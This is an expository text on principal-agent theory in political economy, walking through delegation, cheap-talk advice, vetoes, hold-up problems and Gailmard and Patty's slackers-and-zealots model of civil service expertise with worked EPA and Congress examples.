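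But when agents differ in how readily they overstep, their limits can seem to violate the principle. An agent with a bias of 0.15 and k = 1 gets a cap of 0.05, while an agent with a bias of 0.2 who never oversteps gets a cap of 0.3. The principal still prefers the less biased agent, because her loss is 0.014 with him and 0.029 with the other. She gives him a lower cap because she expects him to exceed it.

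### Officials who cannot reliably do what they intend

Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, consider officials who make mistakes in carrying out policy. For example, a senior official may set clear rules for a pension system but fail to stop his subordinates from favoring particular people. The official in this model has no special knowledge, and the government uses him because somebody has to carry out the law. The outcome can miss his target by up to Ω in either direction, and he may face a penalty if it falls outside the range the law permits.

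His unreliability weakens his reason to obey. If he tries to comply, a mistake may still put him outside the legal range, and if he ignores the law, he may land inside it by luck. Aiming closer to the range therefore reduces his risk of a penalty only slightly. For officials with low capacity, the furthest that any law can move his aim is

p/(2qΩ),

where p is the expected penalty for an outcome outside the law and q is the chance that neither the legislature nor the president steps in to change the outcome. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.5, a law can move his aim by up to 0.2 when Ω is 0.25 but only by 0.1 when Ω is 0.5.

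A stricter law doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ω is 0.5, the legislature wants 0 and the official wants 0.3. The best upper limit is 0.2, and he aims at exactly that. If the legislature lowers the limit to 0.05, he aims at about 0.24, because the chance of a penalty is now high whatever he does. If it lowers the limit to −0.2, he ignores the law and aims at 0.3. For the same reason, an official who wants 0.5 should get a limit of 0.4, so the more distant official gets the more permissive law.

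This reverses the claim about discretion. In Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), standard principles of delegation likewise fail when capacity is low. Jo notes, however, that even in that model the principal does best to appoint the closest agent. The same is true here, where the closer official aims at 0.2 and the more distant one at 0.4. The legislature gives the distant official a looser limit because a tight one would have less effect on him, but it would still prefer the closer official.

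### Principals who disagree

The president nominates the heads of American agencies and the Senate confirms them. Suppose the Senate wants an outcome of 0 and the president wants 0.4. Suppose also that any head they appoint knows ω and has full discretion, so the outcome is always the head's own ideal point. A head at 0 is the Senate's perfect ally but has a bias of 0.4 relative to the president. Among candidates between 0 and 0.4, those closer to the Senate are farther from the president, so the two rank them in opposite orders.

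The president and the Senate can each apply the ally principle, but the result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the current head is at −0.3, the Senate will accept anyone between −0.3 and 0.3, so the president nominates someone at 0.3. If the current head is at 0.2, the Senate rejects anyone closer to the president and the president doesn't want anyone closer to the Senate, so the current head stays. Neither outcome gives either side its closest available ally.

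Disagreement affects discretion in the same way, because the Senate would give its own ally wide limits that the president would want to narrow. The president and the Senate agree only about candidates outside the range between their positions. For example, both prefer a head at 0 to one at −0.1, and both prefer a head at 0.4 to one at 0.5.

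## Taking advice compared with handing over the decision

A principal can use an agent's knowledge without letting him decide. She can ask him what ω is and then choose the policy herself, as Congress does when it calls an agency's scientists to a hearing. If he told the truth, she would get her ideal outcome every time and would have no reason to delegate. But he wants a different policy and knows she will base her choice on his answer, so he has a reason to misreport ω.

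### What a biased agent can credibly report

Suppose the EPA has a bias of 0.1 and finds that ω is 0. Congress wants x = 0, but the EPA wants x = 0.1. If Congress believed the EPA's report, the EPA would report that ω was −0.1 and get the limit it wanted. Congress would expect this and correct every report by 0.1. The EPA would then report −0.2, and so on, so Congress can never take an exact figure at face value.

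Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this problem for an informed sender who uses "cheap talk", meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and cannot be checked. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the published proof and replaced it, but the theorem still holds.

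Ranges can work where exact figures cannot because an agent who wants to exaggerate has to exaggerate a lot. Let ω again be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges. The EPA reports whether the air is much cleaner than expected, meaning that ω is above 0.2. Congress responds with the best policy for the middle of the reported range, which is −0.35 if the air is much cleaner and 0.15 otherwise. If ω is 0.3, the EPA wants a policy of −0.2. It tells the truth because the resulting policy of −0.35 is only 0.15 away from what it wants, while lying would lead to a policy of 0.15, which is 0.35 away.

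The ranges have to be unequal. If Congress split them at 0 and responded with −0.25 and 0.25, an agency that found ω to be 0.05 would want x = 0.05, which is closer to 0.25 than to −0.25, so it would claim that the air was dirty. The dividing line has to move to 2b, where the agency is indifferent between the two responses. Congress therefore learns more when the agency admits that the air is clean, which narrows ω to a range 0.3 wide, than when it says the air is dirty, which leaves a range 0.7 wide.

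If there are more than two ranges, each is wider than the one before by 4b. A larger bias therefore leaves room for fewer ranges, and N of them fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.25, the dividing line between two ranges reaches the edge of the possible states, and advice carries no information.

Advice can fail even when the bias is small. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that there is always an equilibrium in which the principal ignores the agent, who therefore has no reason to say anything useful. Delegation avoids this risk. But Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the agent learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. Comparing delegation with that equilibrium means comparing it with advice at its most useful.

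### The losses from advice and from delegation

When the principal knows only that ω lies in a range of width w, her expected loss is w²/12. With ranges of 0.3 and 0.7, her average loss is

0.3 × (0.3²/12) + 0.7 × (0.7²/12) ≈ 0.031.

Full delegation to the same agent costs her b², or 0.010. For N ranges, the loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The table uses the largest N that each bias allows. Deciding alone costs 0.0833 throughout.

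| Bias b | Ranges | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, full delegation beats advice at every bias for which advice is informative, so the principal should never keep the decision and listen to the agent. When the bias is between 0.25 and about 0.29, the agent's advice is worthless, but the principal still does better to let him decide than to guess. Above 0.29, she should keep the decision and ignore him. Setting the best limits on the agent's discretion strengthens the case for delegating. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) note in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* that a principal who can set those limits in this setting never relies on advice.

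The loss from advice is largest relative to the loss from delegation when the adviser is a close ally. At a bias of 0.01, the principal loses 33 times as much by taking advice as by delegating. There are seven ranges, each 0.04 wider than the one before, and the widest is 0.26 wide, many times the bias. For small biases, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, while the loss from delegation is b², which shrinks much faster as b approaches zero.

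### Dessein's result and its conditions

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this ranking does not depend on the particular numbers. A principal would rather delegate to a better-informed agent than communicate with him, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Doubling the range of ω in the example doubles both thresholds, so advice becomes useless at a bias of 0.5 and full delegation beats guessing up to a bias of about 0.58.

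The result assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, either advice or delegation can be better for her if the conflict depends on something only the agent knows. Suppose his bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, and only he knows which. Her loss from full delegation is still 0.040. If he reports only whether the air is dirtier or cleaner than expected, some reports will exaggerate the dirt and others the cleanliness. Her best response is 0.21 or −0.21, depending on the report, and her loss is 0.039, slightly less than from delegating. His report is more useful to her when she doesn't know which way he leans, since her loss from taking advice would be 0.061 if she knew that his bias was 0.2.

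Dessein's ranking also depends on the agent knowing ω exactly. Ivanov's *Informational control and organizational design* shows that the ranking reverses if the principal can limit the precision of the agent's information without learning its content. She might, for example, commission a survey that shows the agent only which of four equal ranges ω lies in. With a bias of 0.1, he would like a policy 0.1 stricter than hers, but claiming the next range would make it 0.25 stricter, so he reports honestly. Her loss is 0.0052, about half her loss from full delegation to an expert. An expert would misreport whenever he saw that ω was close to a boundary, but an agent with only the survey can't tell when it is.

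In Dessein's comparison, the principal has no information of her own. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that when she has some, advice sometimes does better than delegation, because she can combine what she knows with what the agent tells her.

Finally, the policy can be any point on a line, so even a small disagreement gives the principal a reason to adjust what the agent recommends. *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out that this need not happen when there are only a few options. Suppose the only options are limits of −0.25 and 0.25. An agent with a bias of 0.1 recommends the stricter limit whenever ω is below 0.1. The principal would rather switch at 0, but she doesn't know when ω lies between 0 and 0.1. When the agent recommends the stricter limit, it is also the better choice for her on average, so she follows the recommendation, and she does the same when the agent recommends the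 laxer one. Advice and delegation then lead to the same decision in every state. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent has real authority, although the principal keeps formal authority. The case for formally handing over a decision is therefore weaker for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a drug, than for setting a number.

### Giving the decision to someone in between

Dessein also found cases where the principal should give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the expert has a bias of 0.3, which is too large for either full delegation or useful advice. The principal could give the decision to someone with a bias of 0.15, who then asks the expert. Their biases differ by only 0.15, so the expert can credibly report one of two ranges. The principal's loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if she guesses.

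An intermediary who shared the principal's views exactly would not help her, because the expert would have nothing credible to tell him. This is another exception to the claim that she should appoint the agent closest to her, because her choice of agent changes what other people are willing to say. When the expert's bias is only 0.1, she does better by giving him the decision than by giving it to any intermediary whose views lie between theirs.

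A principal can also give up one decision to get better advice on another. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, considers a principal with two connected activities. If the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, sharing control with the agent can improve communication enough to make up for what she loses. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

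### When the principal can check, commit or overrule

The argument for delegation is weakest when the agent can prove what he knows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to Grossman and Milgrom, whose agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the EPA can show Congress its measurements or stay silent, and Congress takes silence to mean that the air is as clean as it could be. An agency that wants a strict limit will show its measurements whenever the air is any dirtier than that. Congress learns ω, sets x = −ω and gets exactly what it wants, however biased the agency is. This works only if Congress knows that the agency has the measurements, since otherwise silence might mean that the agency doesn't know how clean the air is.

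Some reports fall between proof and cheap talk because nobody can check them, but falsifying them is unpleasant or risky. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite Kartik's result that this discomfort or risk can make communication more informative and more attractive relative to delegation. An official's testimony under oath might therefore be useful even if the official is too biased for an ordinary memo to be.

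A principal who can commit herself to a rule for responding to reports does not need to choose between advice and delegation. With a bias of 0.1, Congress could promise to answer any report of ω with x = 0.1 − ω, up to a maximum of 0.4. The EPA would then report honestly, because the rule gives it the policy it wants unless the maximum prevents it. This has the same effect as giving the EPA discretion with a cap of 0.4, and Congress bears the same loss of 0.0087. To keep the promise, Congress must set a limit that it knows is stricter than it would like. A principal could also, in principle, pay for honesty, but Foerster and Habermacher report Krishna and Morgan's finding that it is never worth buying complete honesty when the principal can commit to payments that depend on the agent's message.

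If the principal keeps the right to overrule the agent and can't commit to not using it, delegation becomes equivalent to advice, because he chooses a policy knowing that she may change it. With a bias of 0.1, her expected loss would then be at least 0.031, as under advice, rather than the 0.010 under full delegation.

A veto is a weaker power, because it lets her reject the agent's proposal but not amend it. Suppose a rejected proposal leaves the policy at 0. With a bias of 0.1 and ω = 0, the agent wants x = 0.1, but she would veto it because she prefers 0. He could get around this by pretending the air was dirtier and asking for more, so she becomes suspicious of moderate requests. In one equilibrium, she rejects any proposal between 0 and 0.4. If ω is between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy stays at 0. If ω is between −0.3 and −0.1, he asks for 0.4, which is more than he wants, and she accepts.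 For all other values of ω, he gets the policy he wants. Her loss is 0.015, 50% more than without the veto.

Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually harms the principal unless the conflict is extreme. When the agent's bias is 0.4, for instance, full delegation gives her a loss of 0.16, while a veto ensures that she does no worse than if she had guessed.

### Drift as the price of information

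Taking advice produces no policy drift on average, because Congress sets the best policy for the middle of each range and the outcomes average 0. But at a bias of 0.1, individual outcomes can be as much as 0.35 above or below 0, because much of what the EPA knows never reaches Congress. Under full delegation at the same bias, policy responds to everything the agency knows, but Congress has to accept drift, since every outcome is 0.1.

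If the two sides could pay each other, an agent with a large bias would have to pay for the right to decide. Foerster and Habermacher show that the payment can also go the other way, in the case of a company's headquarters and a subsidiary that knows its local market better. If the subsidiary's aims are close to those of headquarters, it can charge a fee for taking over the decision, because headquarters gains more from the subsidiary's information than it loses from the difference in aims.

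The agent also loses when he can only advise. With a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is 0.041, compared with zero if he decides. He would lose only 0.010 if he could commit to telling the truth, so his temptation to exaggerate adds more to his loss than the disagreement itself does. Air that is always cleaner than Congress wants need not mean that Congress has lost control of the EPA. If Congress took the decision back and relied on the agency's advice, it would eliminate the average drift but roughly triple its own loss.

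## Why discretion can induce an agent to learn

An EPA that can only advise Congress may also have less reason to find out what ω is, which takes years of research on the chemistry of smog. Tummers (2014), reviewing Gailmard and Patty's *Learning While Governing*, considers two standard remedies for wayward officials, limiting their discretion and making them easier to fire. Neither remedy accounts for the possibility that officials will respond by learning less.

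### The hold-up problem

Expertise in government often takes a lot of time and effort to acquire, is hard for outsiders to verify and is worth little in any other job. Gailmard and Patty give the examples of an agency's accounting and records system and the details of its policy process. An official who spends three years mastering them does all the work before he sees any benefit. The legislature can then dismiss him, or use his knowledge for policies he dislikes, and few other employers would pay him for it. If he expects this, he won't acquire the expertise. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which someone is reluctant to invest because another party can later take away the return.

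The problem also occurs outside government, and the principal can be the one who invests. In *Investing in a Relationship*, Halac studies a case where the agent may capture the returns on the principal's investment by bargaining afterwards.

If a skill is equally useful elsewhere, as training in statistics might be, the wider labor market rewards people for acquiring it. Gailmard and Patty's argument requires only that the official would lose some of the skill's value by leaving. A legislature that could verify expertise might pay a bonus for it. A higher salary for the post is a poor substitute, because an official who has learned nothing would also receive it.

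Discretion is worth more to an official who knows what his policies will do, so Gailmard and Patty treat it as a reward for acquiring expertise. Only an official who cares about policy will value that reward, a point they develop in a two-period model of the civil service. They compare their model with one by Baron, in which journalists with strong political views accept lower wages in return for future chances to slant the news.

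### How much discretion it takes

Suppose ω is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the air turns out either much cleaner or much dirtier than expected. Congress wants a limit of −1 if the air is clean and 1 if it is dirty. The EPA has a bias of 0.6, so it wants −0.4 or 1.6. Congress sets the agency's discretion, D, but cannot tell whether the agency has learned ω.

If the agency knows ω, Congress prefers D = 1. In clean air the agency chooses −0.4 and the outcome is 0.6. In dirty air it wants 1.6 but can go no higher than 1, so the outcome is 0. Congress's expected loss is half of 0.6², or 0.18.

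The informed agency's expected loss is also 0.18, because it gets what it wants in clean air and misses by 0.6 in dirty air. If it doesn't learn ω, it sets x = 0.6 and misses its ideal point by 1 either way, for a loss of 1. Learning is therefore worth 0.82 to the agency, which refuses to learn if the cost is 0.9. Congress would lose 1.36 by leaving the decision to an uninformed agency, so it sets x = 0 itself and loses 1.

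Congress can do better by offering a higher limit. The agency then misses its ideal point by only 1.6 − D in dirty air, so

gain from learning = 1 − (1.6 − D)²/2,

which reaches 0.9 when D is about 1.15. The outcome in dirty air rises from 0 to 0.15, and Congress's loss rises from 0.18 to about 0.19. It gives up about 0.01 compared with what it would get from an agency that was already informed, and avoids a loss of 1. The agency gains as well. Its total loss, including the cost of learning, is 1, compared with 1.36 if Congress decides blind.

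The extra discretion induces the agency to learn ω because only an informed agency benefits from it. An agency that doesn't know ω chooses 0.6 whether the limit is 1 or 1.15.

| Cost of learning | Best limit D | Congress's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| Above 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the cost of learning is 1, Congress has to give the agency full discretion to induce it to learn, and above that no amount of discretion is enough. In a working paper about a biased manager and an employee, Elbl Droguett finds a similar pattern when the employee bears a single lump-sum cost to learn. The best level of discretion rises with that cost until it is complete, even though the manager and employee want different things.

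The result changes if the cost depends on how much effort the employee makes. As the cost rises, the manager should then give him more discretion if his bias is low, but less if it is high. This is probably because effort may fail, and an employee who has learned nothing does more harm with his discretion if he is more biased. In Elbl Droguett's model, the largest bias at which the manager delegates at all is the same for both kinds of cost.

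### Keeping the promise

Congress has to promise the limit of 1.15 before the agency learns ω, but once the agency has learned it, Congress would prefer a limit of 1 again. Cutting the limit to 1 would reduce Congress's loss by about 0.01, but it would raise the agency's loss from 0.10 to 0.18, leaving the agency worse off than if it had never learned ω. An agency that expected the cut would therefore stay ignorant, and Congress would lose 1, about 0.81 more than if it could commit to 1.15.

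Congress would not need to promise more than D = 1 if it could see whether the agency had learned. It could take the decision back from an ignorant agency, raising the agency's loss from 1 to 1.36. Learning would then be worth 1.18 to the agency, more than the cost of 0.9. The threat is believable because Congress would rather decide alone than let an ignorant agency decide.

Congress could also overrule the agency's decision without changing the limit. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that a boss can always overrule a subordinate, so nobody can formally delegate the right to decide within an organization. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) describe the same problem in government, where politicians cannot make a binding contract not to meddle. The alternative is to rely on reputation, as in Alonso and Matouschek's model.

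A congressional committee faces a hold-up problem too. Hirsch and Shotts, in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, trace the idea to a 1987 model by Gilligan and Krehbiel. The committee can work to learn ω, but the full chamber can then use that knowledge to write a different bill. The chamber can encourage the committee to learn by committing in advance to a closed rule, under which it votes on the committee's bill without amending it. Hirsch and Shotts accept that the assumption of advance commitment is open to criticism, because Congress usually grants such rules after the committee has written its bill.

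Hirsch and Shotts also show that the closed rule can backfire. Knowledge of ω helps with any bill, but some other knowledge improves only one policy. They give the example of a Senate committee that worked out how to design a public health insurance plan, which did not help anyone write a more moderate reform. The chamber can benefit from such work only by accepting the policy it was done for.

Suppose the chamber's ideal point is 0, the committee's is 0.6 and existing policy is −0.6. Under a closed rule, the committee can get 0.6 even with a badly designed bill, because the chamber likes 0.6 at least as much as −0.6. Under an open rule, the chamber would amend a badly designed bill to 0. The chamber leaves the bill at 0.6 only if the quality it would lose by amending is worth at least 0.36, the squared distance between 0 and 0.6. The committee therefore has more reason to design the bill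 well under an open rule, which gives it less formal power. For knowledge of this kind, Hirsch and Shotts find that a closed rule is never best for the chamber.

### Initiative and the right to overrule

In the EPA example, Congress never learns ω itself. Aghion and Tirole let the principal investigate as well, so she sometimes has good grounds for overruling the agent.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither picks one at random. The subordinate learns about all the projects with probability e, which takes more effort the higher e is. The boss learns about them with probability E. Each has a favorite project, whose value to that person can be set at 1. The subordinate's favorite is worth α to the boss, and the boss's favorite is worth β to the subordinate.

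If the boss keeps formal authority, she chooses her own favorite when she is informed and approves the subordinate's proposal when she isn't. His knowledge matters only when she is uninformed, so the benefit to him of raising e is 1 − E. If he has formal authority, he chooses his own favorite when he is informed and otherwise accepts her suggestion, if she has one. The benefit of raising e is then 1 − βE. This is larger than 1 − E whenever β is less than 1, so he tries harder to become informed.

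Suppose E is 0.5, β is 0.2 and the subordinate's cost is e²/2, so he chooses e equal to the marginal benefit of raising it. He learns 50% of the time if the boss can overrule him and 90% of the time if she can't. Her expected profit, before her own costs of investigating, is E + (1 − E)eα if she keeps authority and eα + (1 − e)E if she gives it up. If α is 0.9, giving up authority raises her profit from 0.725 to 0.86. If α is 0.6, giving up authority lowers her profit from 0.65 to 0.59, because his extra effort more often leads to projects that suit her badly.

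A boss who keeps formal authority can still get some of the same initiative from her subordinate if she is too busy to investigate. With α at 0.9, a boss who learns about the projects only one time in ten earns 0.83, compared with 0.725 when she learns half the time. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organizations always have overloaded managers. Urgent decisions have a similar effect, and so does splitting control among several superiors who must all agree before intervening. The vetoes that stop the House, the Senate and the President from correcting a drifting agency likewise make their grant of discretion more believable.

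An agent's greater initiative may not be enough to justify giving up authority. Itoh and Morita (2023), in *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations*, study a principal and an agent who favor different projects, where the principal's preference is at least as strong as the agent's. If the agent would only investigate and choose a project, the principal always keeps authority. She may give it up if he also has to carry out the project, because he works harder on a project he likes and so has more reason to find out whether it will succeed.

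### Removing the safe option

A referee suggested to Aghion and Tirole a case in which delegation makes the subordinate put less effort into learning. Suppose the subordinate already knows of a project that is worth 0.6 to him and is bad for the boss. With formal authority he can always choose it, so learning about the other projects is worth only 0.4 to him. In the example above, his effort e is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 when the boss can overrule him. Aghion and Tirole reply that the boss would forbid that project in advance or keep a veto over it.

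*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) centers on forbidding a fallback. In the model, the principal and agent agree completely about what to do in each state, so b is zero. The agent still investigates too little, because he supplies all the effort and ignores the benefit to the principal.

In Szalay's introductory example, the best action is left, middle or right, depending on the state, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The principal and the agent each lose 4 if the action taken is one step away from the best one, and 16 if it is two steps away. An agent who doesn't know the state picks the middle and loses 3 on average. Knowing the state would reduce his loss to zero, so learning is worth 3 to him. If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent loses 7 on average. An informed agent loses 4 in the middle state and nothing in the others,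 or 1 on average, so learning is now worth 6 to him.

If learning costs 3.5, the ban makes the agent learn, and the principal's expected loss falls from 3 to 1. The agent is worse off by 1.5, but the principal gains 2 and can compensate him. If learning costs between 4 and 6, the ban still makes him learn, but he loses more than she gains.

A ban on moderate policies has the same effect when ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose an unbiased agent may not choose a policy between −0.1 and 0.1. If he is ignorant, he must always choose a policy 0.1 away from his best guess, and his expected loss rises from 0.083 to 0.093. If he is informed, the ban affects him only one time in five and usually moves his policy by less than 0.1, so his expected loss rises from zero to 0.0007.

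Szalay proves that the best ban, if there is one, covers a symmetric range around the policy that an ignorant agent would choose and allows the extremes. In his numerical examples, the banned range covers about 4.5 percent of the possible actions when every state is equally likely, and about 17 percent when intermediate states are rare. A ban isn't worthwhile for an agent who cares very little about the decision, because he responds too weakly to it, or for one who cares so much that he would investigate anyway.

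Szalay's real-world examples include judges, who must convict or acquit, and recruiting committees in political science departments, which must reject a candidate or pay for a campus visit because they can't hold a preliminary interview. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because such rules may have other purposes. Anesi and Seidmann explained a similar restriction on juries as a way to control bias among people who already know the evidence.

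The principal must again be able to commit, this time to restricting the agent's options, because if the agent investigates and learns nothing, both would want to restore the middle option. Szalay therefore applies his model only where the principal can't easily relent, as with judges, since nobody changes the law for each trial.

### Where freedom encourages learning

Aghion and Tirole get more learning by giving the agent more freedom, while Szalay gets it by restricting the agent's options. They make different assumptions about what an ignorant agent can choose. In Aghion and Tirole's main model he has no safe option, so the right to decide helps him only if he learns. Szalay's agent has a tolerable compromise available, and removing it leaves him worse off if he stays ignorant. Freedom therefore encourages learning when only an informed agent would use it, but discourages learning when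 it gives an uninformed agent an acceptable choice. Szalay agrees with Holmström that freedom to choose extreme options encourages learning, so his disagreement with Aghion and Tirole is about intermediate options.

Congress can use both effects in the EPA example with a learning cost of 0.9. Suppose it permits only two policies, −1 and 1.07. An informed agency chooses −1 in clean air and 1.07 in dirty air. An ignorant agency can no longer choose 0.6, so it chooses 1.07, and its expected loss rises from 1 to 1.22. Learning is now worth just over 0.9 to the agency, so it learns, and Congress loses only 0.002 instead of 0.19. Most of this improvement comes from controlling the agency's bias, because the agency has to choose −1 in clean air instead of the −0.4 it wants. Congress can fit the menu so closely to its own preferences only because there are two possible states. Ball and Gao study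 the more general problem of a biased agent who must bear a cost to learn.

Discretion also affects what an agent chooses to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models an expert whose ideal action is only partly aligned with the decision maker's, and who can investigate either. If he has the right to decide, he learns which action is best for himself and takes it. If he can only advise, the decision maker discounts advice based on that kind of information. In some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and she then does better by keeping the decision. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) likewise finds that taking advice may often be better than delegating when the expert has to pay for his information. Dessein's preference for delegation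 over advice therefore may not hold for an agent who still has to learn.

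## Gailmard and Patty's model of slackers and zealots

Discretion can reward an official for learning only if he cares about policy. Gailmard and Patty built a theory of the civil service on this point in *Slackers and Zealots*, published in 2007 after a 2004 draft. Officials in their model are either zealots, who care about policy outcomes as well as pay, or slackers, who care only about pay. Both kinds start out ignorant and can leave for a better-paid job outside government. Gailmard and Patty use the model to work out which officials learn, which ones stay, and how much discretion Congress gives them.

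### The order of moves

The model has two periods. Congress first sets the discretion, D1, of a newly hired official, who then finds out whether he is a zealot. Congress knows the probability of this, ζ, but cannot see which kind of official it has hired. The official next decides whether to learn, at a cost of c. The state, ω, takes a new value each period, and an official who learns sees it in every period he serves. The official then sets policy within the limits of his discretion and decides whether to leave.

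The government job pays r per period, and the outside job pays a higher wage, w. An official who wants to stay keeps his job with probability ρ, his tenure security, and otherwise has to take the outside job. If he stays, Congress can see whether he has become an expert and sets his discretion for the second period, giving an expert D2. If he leaves, a newcomer takes over with discretion D1.

Losses in this model are absolute distances instead of squared distances. Congress loses |y| in each period and a zealot loses |y − b|, whether or not he still has the job. For example, a zealot who has left the EPA for a law firm still cares how clean the air is.

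In the previous section's example, Congress had to promise the EPA a more generous limit than it would later want to give. In Gailmard and Patty's model, Congress makes no such promise and sets discretion anew in the second period. The zealot's reward for learning is whatever discretion Congress then wants to give an expert.

### When a zealot learns

Let φ1(D) be a zealot's policy payoff when he knows ω and has discretion D, and φ0(D) his payoff when he doesn't know ω. Each is minus the average distance between the outcome and his ideal point. If he leaves, the policy payoff he expects from a newcomer is

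R = ζφ1(D1) + (1 − ζ)φ0(D1).

This assumes, as Gailmard and Patty do, that a newcomer who is a zealot learns if first-period zealots do, and that an ignorant slacker sets the same policy as an ignorant zealot would.

Over both periods, a zealot who learns and asks to stay expects

r + φ1(D1) − c + ρ[r + φ1(D2)] + (1 − ρ)[w + R].

A zealot who doesn't learn has no reason to stay, because the pay is worse and Congress won't give him more discretion than it would give a newcomer. He leaves and expects

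r + φ0(D1) + w + R.

Subtracting one from the other gives the learning condition:

(1 − ρζ)[φ1(D1) − φ0(D1)] + ρ[r − w + φ1(D2) − φ0(D1)] ≥ c.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that ω is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A zealot has a bias of 0.4, one official in five is a zealot, the outside job pays 0.1 more than the government, and learning costs 1.2. Congress's best discretion limit, D, for an expert is 1. In clean air an expert zealot gets his ideal outcome of 0.4, and in dirty air the limit holds the outcome at 0, so he and Congress each miss their ideal points by 0.2 on average. If the official is ignorant, he and Congress each miss by 1 on average, whatever his discretion. Congress therefore loses nothing by setting D at 1 for newcomers too.

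Knowing ω is worth 0.8 to a zealot in each period, too little to justify a cost of 1.2 if he expects to serve only once. If he stays for the second period, he gains another 0.8 compared with leaving the job to someone ignorant. He gives up 0.1 in pay, and he also loses the one-in-five chance that his replacement would have learned ω, which is worth 0.16. The net gain from staying is 0.54, so the learning condition becomes

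0.8 + 0.54ρ ≥ 1.2,

and ρ must be at least about 0.74.

Tenure alone makes the difference in this example, because D1 and D2 are both 1. An official who becomes an expert gains no extra discretion, only more time to use what he knows. He still needs some discretion, because knowing ω would be worth nothing to him if D = 0.

Gailmard and Patty's first proposition is that the highest cost a zealot will bear to learn rises with his tenure security. In the example it rises from 0.8 when ρ is 0 to 1.34 when ρ is 1. This argument for tenure differs from the usual one, which is that merit systems select better people. Gailmard and Patty point out that even if a patronage system hired the same people, their short horizons would keep them from learning. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) compares dismissal at will with dismissal for cause in a model where an official's competence is fixed,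 so tenure cannot affect it.

Congress does not want to dismiss the experts that tenure protects, because it expects to lose 0.2 with an experienced zealot and 0.84 with a newcomer, who is probably a slacker. The threat to the zealot's job therefore has to come from outside the model. Gailmard and Patty's 2004 draft mentions a change of the party in power and the political purges of the Soviet Union and China. An official who expects a purge may not acquire expertise even in years without one.

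### How much discretion Congress gives

According to the second proposition, Congress gives no discretion if it expects nobody to learn. If it expects zealots to learn, it gives a proven expert at least as much discretion as a newcomer.

The example hides the difference between newcomers and experts because ω takes only two values. Suppose instead that ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, that zealots have a bias of 0.2, and that one official in five is still a zealot. The best limit for an expert is 1/2 − b, or 0.3, as before. A newcomer is an ignorant slacker four times out of five, and with a limit of 0.3 he would set x at 0.2 for no good reason. If Congress expects zealots to learn, the best limit for newcomers is

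D1 = ζ(1/2 − b) = 0.06.

Under these limits, knowing ω in his first period is worth only 0.04 to a zealot. In his second period, it is worth 0.19 to him to be an expert with a limit of 0.3 rather than watch an ignorant newcomer set policy. The extra discretion therefore does act as a reward for learning here.

In the model, Congress restricts newcomers because an ignorant slacker is assumed to behave like an ignorant zealot. A slacker doesn't care about policy and might just as well set x = 0, as Congress would like. Congress would then have no reason to restrict newcomers more than experts. Gailmard and Patty chose the assumption partly because it makes their case harder to prove. If slackers did as Congress wished, zealots would lose more by leaving and would be more eager to stay.

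### Clerkship and politicized competence

According to the third proposition, Congress's preferred equilibrium takes one of two forms. In a "regime of clerkship", a term from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, nobody learns and everybody leaves after one period. Congress gives no discretion, and officials carry out the policy x = 0. In "politicized competence", every zealot learns and tries to stay, while every slacker does not learn and leaves.

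Politicized competence requires that the learning condition hold at the levels of discretion Congress would choose, and that Congress prefer the result to clerkship. In the example with two states, Congress's loss over both periods is 2 under clerkship and, with ρ at 0.75, 1.58 under politicized competence. The improvement is modest because most officials are still slackers.

The fourth proposition lists conditions that lead to clerkship: tenure security close to zero, a share of zealots close to one, a very large bias, government pay far enough below outside pay, or a very high cost of learning. The table changes one number in the example at a time and shows how much tenure security zealots then need before they will learn.

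| Change to the example | Tenure security needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Cost of learning 1.1 instead of 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Cost of learning 1.4 | No level is enough |
| Pay gap 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Pay gap 0.3 | No level is enough |
| Share of zealots 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Share of zealots 0.4 | No level is enough |
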